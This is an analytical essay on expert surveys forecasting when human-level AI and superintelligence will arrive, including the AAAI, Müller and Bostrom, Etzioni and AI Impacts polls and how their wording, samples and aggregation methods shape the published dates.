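The report's best-known finding by far is that 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, so this is probably 76% of those who chose AGI rather than of all 475.

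The question was about one route to AGI and gave no date, so the result does not show that three-quarters of AI researchers think AGI is unlikely. Suppose a respondent thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling alone produces AGI by 2035, and a 50% chance that new ideas will do so by then if scaling doesn't. She would belong to the 76%, even though her overall chance of AGI by 2035 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

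The result also depends on what respondents counted as "current approaches". By March 2025, OpenAI was selling models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Respondents who included that method were making a strong claim, because the systems of 2026 largely scale it up. Those who had only larger text predictors in mind were claiming much less, and later events give them little reason to think they were wrong.

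Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress: initial training on data, reinforcement learning, test-time compute (letting a model do more computation on each question) and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and keep working through a long task). Todd, a commentator, bet in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and he finds that so far they have. He also finds that almost everyone, including AI experts and himself, expected slower progress over the 18 months to October 2026 than actually occurred. Todd is assessing his own forecasts, but bias is less of a concern than usual because he reports that he underestimated progress.

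Those 18 months began just after the AAAI report came out, so anyone who read the 76% as a forecast of a slowdown was badly misled. The respondents may still have been right. The 2026 Stanford panel agrees that the older kind of scaling is running into limits, and progress continued partly because developers found other things to scale. Whether that counts as a new approach or more of the same depends largely on the definition, and the survey didn't give one.

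For the same reason, the answer would be hard to score even if AGI arrived tomorrow. People would argue over whether scaling or new ideas had produced it, and both would certainly have contributed. A clean test would take the methods public in March 2025, add only data and computing power, and measure how capable the resulting AI became. No company is likely to spend billions of dollars building AI with outdated methods just to run this test.

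### How governments' experts report disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report* began with the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs the report. The first full edition, published in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026.

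A group this large and political was unlikely to agree on a date for AGI, so the International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement instead. The 2025 edition reported that experts variously thought slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress possible in the coming years. It also reported that some experts found it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some found it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but was serious enough to deserve attention.

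Reporting this disagreement is more informative than presenting a single view, as the Stanford panel did in 2016. Readers of that report had to learn from the newspapers that respected researchers rejected what it said about superhuman machines. But "some experts" could mean three of the 96 or 60 of them. The AAAI survey gives shares of respondents but no probabilities, and Bengio's group gives neither, at least for these questions.

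The 2025 edition was more precise about inputs. It projected that, if recent trends continued, some models would be trained with about 100 times as much computation as the largest models of 2023 by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Both figures imply roughly fourfold growth a year. The end of 2026 is now weeks away, but companies seldom publish how much computation they use, so checking the projection will depend on outsiders' estimates. Even a model trained with 10,000 times the computation might perform less well than its developers hoped.

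The International AI Safety Report needed an update before it was published. Bengio's group finished writing in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for a model named o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and of abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note saying that progress might be faster than the text suggested. The third Stanford panel seems to have expected the same problem with its own report, writing, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

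The 2026 edition describes three paths for AI's capabilities up to 2030. Progress could slow or stop because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically, for example if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research.

The list can't be wrong, since one of these three will happen almost by definition, and without probabilities it doesn't show what the experts expect. It is useful if readers can tell early which path AI is on, and for software the report gives a starting point. According to the report, AI agents could reliably complete tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If that length kept tripling every year, it would pass three hours towards the end of 2027 and reach about 40 hours, a working week, by early 2030.

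METR's measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos came in May 2026, three months after the report. The half-hour figure was already some months old when the report appeared, and such measurements are rough, but software skills have clearly been on the fast path, well above the middle one. This progress may not have the suggested cause, since developers could also have achieved it by spending more money. The result can't be extended to robots, because the three paths have no comparable starting point for them.

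The United Nations is adopting the same approach to disagreement. In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreements among scientists. The panel is supposed to inform policy without recommending any.

The United Nations' climate panel, which works under a similar rule, has long reduced the vagueness of such terms by attaching a range of probabilities to each. "Unlikely" means at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. If AAAI's questionnaire had done the same, its 76% figure would have amounted to a numerical forecast, with most respondents giving scaling at most a 33% chance of success.

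## Two polls on superintelligence: Müller and Bostrom, and Etzioni

AI researchers were polling one another long before any of these panels met. In 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how many years it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place the poll at a lecture series in London, but Michie described his respondents only as British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the answers as percentages, but these add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, one person chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50.

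Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this poll doesn't support early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. The middle answer of 50 years pointed to 2022, the year ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT didn't match adult human intelligence, but 50 years was a much better guess than 20. Of Michie's respondents who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

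Later polls show how much the answer depends on who is asked. At a conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 41% of 123 respondents said it would take more than 50 years for machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. Three years later, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, polled 21 people at a conference on AGI. Their median date for an even chance that AI would pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation well enough to pass as human, was 2040. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI.

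Most of the 21 thought that an extra $100 billion a year would make little difference, and several feared that it would slow the field down by attracting people who cared more about grants than research. Many expected the decisive ideas to come from a few dedicated researchers. In the event, ideas did matter, but so did enormous spending on computing power. Most of the group also thought that AGI probably wouldn't need robots, and that view has held up better.

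### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sent a larger poll to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". This bar is much lower than the AI Impacts surveys' "every task". Müller and Bostrom later wished they had explained "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in. The difference matters for robots because a great many people do manual work.

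They polled four groups:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were sceptical of claims about rapid progress.
- AGI: people at two conferences on AGI and its effects, held in Oxford in December 2012.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence.
- TOP100: the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

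Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. They then assumed HLMI existed and gave the chance of superintelligence within 2 years and within 30 years. Superintelligence here meant a machine that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. The last column of the table gives the average, rather than the median, chance that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad.

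| Group | Replies | HLMI 10% likely | HLMI 50% likely | HLMI 90% likely | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% | 21% |
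| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% | 31% |

People usually quote the bottom row, which is the least informative. The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies, which pulled the combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI forward to 2040, although the other three groups gave dates between 2048 and 2050. The combined estimate for superintelligence was skewed in the same way. Respondents overall thought it 75% likely within 30 years of HLMI, while the most cited researchers put the chance at no more than 50%.

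The later dates are also less reliable than they seem. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year, and 28 of the 170 did so for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. Counting "never" as later than any year would have made the combined date of 2075 later. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50% question, where the larger problem was a few extremely late dates that pulled the mean to 2081, 41 years after the median.

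Before asking for dates, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, partly to make them think about what building it would involve. Respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, while artificial neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets each got between 35% and 40%. Today's leading systems are built mainly from the last three. Only 4% chose robotics, though 35% chose "embodied systems", so many respondents may have thought a body would help a machine think without expecting robotics to be a main contributor.

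### Who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had argued for decades that AI was failing, refused to take part. He told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided". If others declined for the same reason, the published dates are too early to represent the views of everyone invited.

Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this bias by emailing 28 people who hadn't replied and pressing them to answer, and three did. The two from the TOP100 group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it much later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry about bias, but accepted that the sample was too small for confidence. The check was also subject to the same bias, since 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, and people like Dreyfus were probably among them.

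Career choice can also cause selection bias. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) explains that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, and that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But those who work on AGI may also know the most about it, so a pollster who leaves them out removes some bias but also loses some knowledge, and can't tell how much of each. In later surveys, Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published at leading AI venues and tested whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to reply.

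### Etzioni's question to the AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni, the Stanford panel member who had complained about fearmongering, ran his own poll in March 2016, when he was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. On his behalf, AAAI sent a single question to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills, and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the results for the 80 Fellows (41%) who replied.

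| Answer | Share | Fellows | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | To March 2026 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | March 2026 to March 2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | After March 2041 |
| Never | 25% | 20 | – |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) relied on opinion surveys for its dates. The article's subtitle referred to the views of "the people who should really know", which implied that Bostrom had asked the wrong people.

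The charge was fair for the combined sample. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the invitation told respondents that Bostrom would use the results in his book. But the charge was unfair to the TOP100 group, who were at least as eminent as the Fellows. The skew affected the estimate of danger more than the date. Asking only the TOP100 group would have lowered the average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from 18% to 8%, and moved the date for an even chance of HLMI from 2040 to 2050.

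Dafoe and Russell objected in a reply that November that Etzioni had not asked his respondents about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of their TOP100 respondents saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Russell had answered Etzioni's question with "more than 25 years", and his answer was then used as evidence that he wasn't worried. Bostrom thought the dates in his own surveys were, if anything, too early.

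Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's data would equally have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". That headline overstates the result in the other direction, because someone can expect superintelligence without thinking it inevitable. In his response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI's risks by data, but he had collected data only on when superintelligence would arrive.

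### How far the polls disagree

One way to compare the polls is to estimate how a typical member of the TOP100 group would have answered Etzioni. Someone with all of that group's median views would give HLMI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. If the probability rose evenly between those years, it would reach about 36% in March 2041, when Etzioni's 25 years end. Even if superintelligence followed HLMI at once, this person would think it more likely to come after that date than before it.

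In fact she expects a delay: she gives superintelligence a 5% chance of arriving within 2 years of HLMI and a 50% chance within 30 years. If these chances also rise evenly over time, and superintelligence can't come before HLMI, her chance of superintelligence by March 2041 is about 8%, so she would have answered "more than 25 years", like most of the Fellows.

The same calculation for the AGI group gives about 22%. The typical enthusiast at the Oxford conferences would therefore have chosen the same answer as a Fellow who thought the chance before 2041 was one in a thousand. Etzioni's poll could not distinguish the two views because respondents chose the most likely period instead of giving a probability. Someone deciding whether to prepare for superintelligence needs to know which view is right.

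These figures are rough because they treat medians from different questions as one person's beliefs. But they are accurate enough to show that, given Müller and Bostrom's results, we would have expected a large majority to choose "more than 25 years."

The 25% who answered "never" are harder to compare with the earlier respondents. Only 4% of those respondents said HLMI would never become 50% likely, but HLMI is easier to achieve than superintelligence. A Fellow could believe that machines will match typical workers in most professions and still doubt that any machine will far exceed the best human minds in nearly everything, including wisdom. Other Fellows may have chosen "never" to mean "probably not", because Etzioni didn't offer that option.

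### From "more than 25 years" to "no threat"

According to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni reached his conclusion about danger by treating 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". But if superintelligence won't arrive before 2041, that means only that it won't harm anyone before then. They compared his reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away.

The more important question is how long preparation takes. If superintelligence is 40 years off and making it safe takes 30 years of research, the work has to start within 10 years. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) argues for early work this way. Its two writers expected HLMI later than most AI scientists did, but they wanted research to begin at once because they thought it would probably take several decades. The case for starting early depends on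 that estimate, and nobody knows whether it is right.

A distant date does weaken the argument for some kinds of early work, though it isn't a reason to think that there is no threat. Researchers who tried in 2012 to make HLMI safe might well have planned for machines based on cognitive science, the most popular choice in Müller and Bostrom's poll, and wasted much of their effort on the wrong kind of machine. This is a reason to study general problems first, such as how to give a machine a goal that doesn't lead it to do harm.

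Dafoe and Russell also warned against trusting experts who rule a technology out. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But they chose this example because Rutherford was wrong. Experts have also dismissed many ideas that did come to nothing, and few people remember those.

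None of the Fellows expected superintelligence by March 2026, and it had not arrived by then. The next period, which runs to March 2041 and which only six of them chose, has now begun. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer wrote in November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance that developers will build it in 2027, though he would count a system that could fully automate AI research, which is a lower standard than Bostrom's. If a machine meets Bostrom's definition before March 2041, 74 of the 80 Fellows will have been wrong.

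### Do experts predict differently from other people?

Etzioni's appeal to people who should really know assumes that experts are better than others at predicting AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) seemed to show that they are not. Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. The predictions came from a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled at the Singularity Institute, an AI research group. About a third of the expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the two sets of predictions were indistinguishable, and that both resembled 15 predictions that had already failed.

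The comparison was based on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority or something else, such as a model or an argument. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among others, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but many people still repeat the original finding.

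Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them. People working on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates for the predictions made since 2000: 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside all these groups. The 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher is large enough to change the result of a poll that mixes them.

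Laypeople sometimes give earlier dates than experts. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked both groups the same questions. The median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts. But these non-experts were reading an online article about a program that had just beaten professional poker players, so they were probably more impressed by AI than the average person. Non-experts range from such readers to people who have never thought about the subject, and a pollster can get an early or a late date by choosing which of them to ask.

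None of these comparisons shows who is more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala had a better argument about accuracy, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect it. Experts learn to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. People predicting the first human-level AI get no such practice.

They also distinguished between progress that comes from hard work and money, which people can forecast fairly well, and progress that needs a new insight. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge used AI assistance for the proof he announced in November 2026, so anyone trying to predict its date in 2012 would have had to forecast AI as well.

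## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts sends its survey to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues, whatever their views on the future, to avoid the kind of selection that skewed Müller and Bostrom's poll. It has done so four times since 2016, with almost the same questions each time.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of FAOL by 2098.

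| Round | Respondents | HLMI 50% likely by | FAOL 50% likely by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which launched during those months. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two venues to six, but that probably didn't cause the shift, since Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample.

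Forecasts for individual tasks changed much less than forecasts of when AI would be able to do everything. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, and on average the forecast date for a task moved only one year earlier.

The 2042 date is already old. Respondents gave it in the month OpenAI announced its o3 model, before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and long before the Riemann proof. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still cited 2047 as the newest estimate from a large survey. Most of the researchers who answered in 2024 would probably give earlier dates if asked again today, though perhaps not for work that needs a robot.

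### The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in 2019, between the first two AI Impacts rounds. They wrote to 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the leading machine-learning conferences from which AI Impacts had drawn its 2016 sample, and 524 took part. They also recontacted people who had answered in 2016. Asking the same people again is useful because AI Impacts invites a new year's authors each time, so its results can change between rounds because the respondents are different as well as because researchers have changed their minds.

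The combined forecast in 2019 gave human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2060, and people Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time held similar views to the 2016 respondents. But *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. Their target of 90% of tasks was easier than AI Impacts' "every task", so it should have produced an earlier date. Either researchers had become slightly more pessimistic by 2019 or, more likely, they didn't pay much attention to the difference between 90% and 100%.

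### Who answered

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published in 2022 at five major conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and found email addresses for 92% of them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot that offered payment to about a thousand people and no payment to another thousand. Payment raised the response rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50, which they could also give to charity.

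Even so, only 15% of the people with working addresses answered, compared with 17% in 2022 and 10% in 2024. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't very concerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to this kind of criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, citing an analysis of 199 surveys which suggests that a response rate of about 10% is normal for an invitation list this long. This defends the surveyors' effort, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample.

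Her other arguments are better. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't tell that the survey would ask about human extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in disgust at the questions about risk. This argument is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.

Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, because interest in the subject is unlikely to have led them to fill in the questionnaire. These respondents gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction or something similarly bad, the same as the whole sample. Only about 10% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs or that they had given it "a great deal" of thought.

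Most of these checks concern the answers on risk and are weaker evidence about the dates. The known biases probably make the forecast dates too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI earlier than those who took theirs in North America, but were only 84% as likely as average to respond. According to Portfolio, the surveyors also think the 2024 sample had too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues on the list. Those researchers have seen the newest models and probably expect faster progress, though they have a financial interest in believing it.

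There may be an opposite bias from people who, like Hubert Dreyfus, refuse to answer because they think the whole subject is misguided. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them included the harm they thought such research would do among their reasons. Twelve replies from tens of thousands of emails are too few to show how common that attitude is.

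### Two questions, 69 years apart

HLMI covers every task, and FAOL covers every occupation. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. It might even come slightly earlier, because its definition requires only that the machines could be built.

In 2023 respondents put it 69 years later. AI Impacts had assigned the two questions at random, so the gap can't be the result of asking two different kinds of researcher. It isn't produced by the statistics either, because it is there in the raw answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answer to each version of the two questions:

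| What the survey asked for | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until it is 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until it is 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until it is 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they point out that the questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone answering the FAOL question could allow for a world war or a ban on AI research.

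This can't explain much of the gap. On Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when HLMI is already slightly more than 50% likely. If respondents thought the two were the same event and that only a disruption could stop it, they would have to put the chance of avoiding disruption until then at no more than 40%, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The typical AI researcher would therefore have to think that a catastrophe or a ban big enough to stop AI was at least 60% likely within 28 years.

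The other difference, in what respondents were asked beforehand, is a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, they had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be replaced, and estimate when that would happen, so they reached FAOL with a particular, very difficult job in mind. People who were asked about "every task" had no such preparation, and many of them probably thought of the tasks that AI was already getting better at.

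If this is right, the gap arises partly because the listed occupations remind respondents of work that would need robots. Three of the four involve some physical work, and surgery involves a great deal. "Every task" covers just as much physical work but doesn't bring it to mind. The people who gave the later dates would then have thought harder about what full automation requires, which would be a reason to trust those dates more. But someone who has just spent several minutes thinking of jobs that machines can't do may overestimate how long those jobs will remain safe. AI Impacts could test how much the preparation matters by asking half the people who get the HLMI question about the four occupations first.

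Respondents may also have thought of an occupation as more than its tasks. A nurse, for example, is responsible for patients and has to coordinate many small jobs over a shift. But coordinating them is also a task, so this reading might explain the respondents' answers but doesn't make them consistent. Others may have made the same mistake as Sarma and colleagues and thought about when employers would actually replace their staff.

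Researchers in the 2023 survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered while they had been working in it. If each field continued at the same speed, the median field would reach human level in 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. However, this calculation depends on researchers knowing how much distance is left, and the last part may be the hardest, as it was for self-driving cars.

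Readers usually hear only about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He recommends giving the answers to the two questions equal weight and combining them, which, with his other changes to the method, gives a 50% date of 2073. Using a combined date would stop people from picking the one they prefer. But 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers. If one question made respondents think more clearly, the better estimate is nearer to that question's date.

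### Fixing the year or fixing the probability

The wording also matters within each question. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years instead of years for fixed probabilities, which doubled the predicted time to HLMI in 2023. The raw answers show the same effect. The median respondent asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40.

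The effect also appears in forecasts about concrete, familiar events. In the forecasts for retail salespeople that Adamczewski examined, the median respondent who was given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043. Of the respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, about 85% put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has established the cause. One possibility is that respondents take the numbers in the question as hints. Someone who sees "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may think of 40 years as a long but not absurd time, and spread her probabilities accordingly. A respondent asked for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely has to give a date even if she doubts that it will ever happen. With fixed years, she can express the same doubt by entering 0% for all three.

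This framing effect makes any single date less trustworthy, but it distorts comparisons between rounds less because AI Impacts uses both formats every time. The estimates fell enough between 2022 and 2023 that even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

### How thousands of answers become one date

To combine the two formats, AI Impacts needs a probability for every year, so it fits a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This is a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times, and its density is

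f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

Here t is the number of years from now, k sets the curve's shape, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. AI Impacts chooses the k and θ that minimize the squared differences between the person's stated probabilities and the curve's. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year to find the published 50% date.

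Suppose there are only two respondents. The optimist thinks HLMI is 10% likely in 1.5 years, 50% likely in 10 years and 90% likely in 33 years. The sceptic's dates are ten times as far away, at 15, 100 and 332 years. A gamma distribution with k = 1 fits both of them almost exactly, and with m for the person's median, the probability that HLMI has arrived by year t is then

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

| Years from now | Optimist (m = 10) | Sceptic (m = 100) | Average |
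|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after 26 years, whereas the median of the two medians, 10 and 100 years, is 55 years. The averaged date is earlier because the optimist becomes nearly certain of HLMI long before the sceptic does. After 26 years, the optimist's 84% and the sceptic's 16% average to 50%, although neither forecaster's own median is 26 years.

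Adding a second sceptic with the same views makes the difference clearer. The median of the three medians is 100 years, since two of the three people gave that answer. The averaged curve reaches 50% after 46 years, less than half that time, because it includes the one optimist's forecast.

The sceptics have more influence on the averaged curve at high probabilities. With the original two respondents, the curve reaches 90% after 232 years, while the midpoint of their two 90% dates is about 183 years. Averaging the curves therefore makes the forecast more spread out than the typical person's.

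There is still a good argument for averaging the respondents' probabilities. If a reader thinks that the optimist and the sceptic are equally likely to be right, her own probability for each year should be the average of theirs. The median is better if she suspects that some of the extreme answers are careless or silly, and a few do look that way. The mean answer to "How many years until FAOL is 50% likely?" was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski prefers the median, but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. When he analyses the HLMI and FAOL questions separately for the 2023 survey, his 50% date for each is similar to the one in the original analysis.

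The choice matters much more away from the middle. On the averaged curve, FAOL doesn't become 80% likely until 2843. That date doesn't describe a common opinion. Adamczewski checked how likely each respondent's curve made FAOL by 2080 or 2100, and found one large group near 0% and another near 100%, so the average of the curves rises slowly.

This also helps explain why the FAOL date has changed so much. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, although AI improved a great deal in that time, and then 48 years earlier in a little over a year. On the 2023 curve, each extra percentage point of probability takes about two years on average between 20% and 50%, and about 24 years between 50% and 80%. When a curve is this flat, a fairly small change in what people believe can move the 50% date by decades. The HLMI curve is steeper around its 50% point, so the 13-year drop in its date is better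 evidence that opinion had changed.

The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with curves that match every answer exactly. Some of the gamma fits are terrible, though, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

A single date also hides how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's combined version of the two questions, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. The narrow band around the averaged curve in the published graphs shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not the range of opinion.

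### What respondents expect after HLMI

AI Impacts also asked what would happen once HLMI existed. In 2023 it asked each respondent one of three questions, and around 300 people answered each question.

AI Impacts asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. In the survey's version, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up progress in AI itself, and within five years technology could be advancing more than ten times as fast. The median answer was "about even chance", but some 47% put the chance at 40% or lower, while 29% put it above 60%.

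Respondents also estimated how likely machine intelligence was to dramatically increase the rate of technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. The median estimates were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30 years. So most respondents expected a dramatic acceleration eventually, but doubted it would be sudden.

The third asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median estimates were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within 30 years. In 2016 the 30-year estimate was 50%, the same as among the most-cited researchers Müller and Bostrom surveyed.

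The question behind this last answer counted a machine as vastly better if it was "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine that did every job exactly as well as a person for a hundredth of the price would qualify. Such a machine would transform the economy without being far more intelligent than the best human minds. People often treat the answer as a forecast of superintelligence, but the median for superintelligence itself is probably below 60%, and the survey can't show by how much.

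Combining these answers with the dates gives only a rough estimate, because it mixes an average from one question with a median from another. If HLMI is 50% likely by 2047, and there is a 60% chance that vastly better machines follow within 30 years, then the chance of such machines by 2077 is at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The true figure would be higher, since HLMI could also arrive after 2047 and still lead to such machines before 2077.

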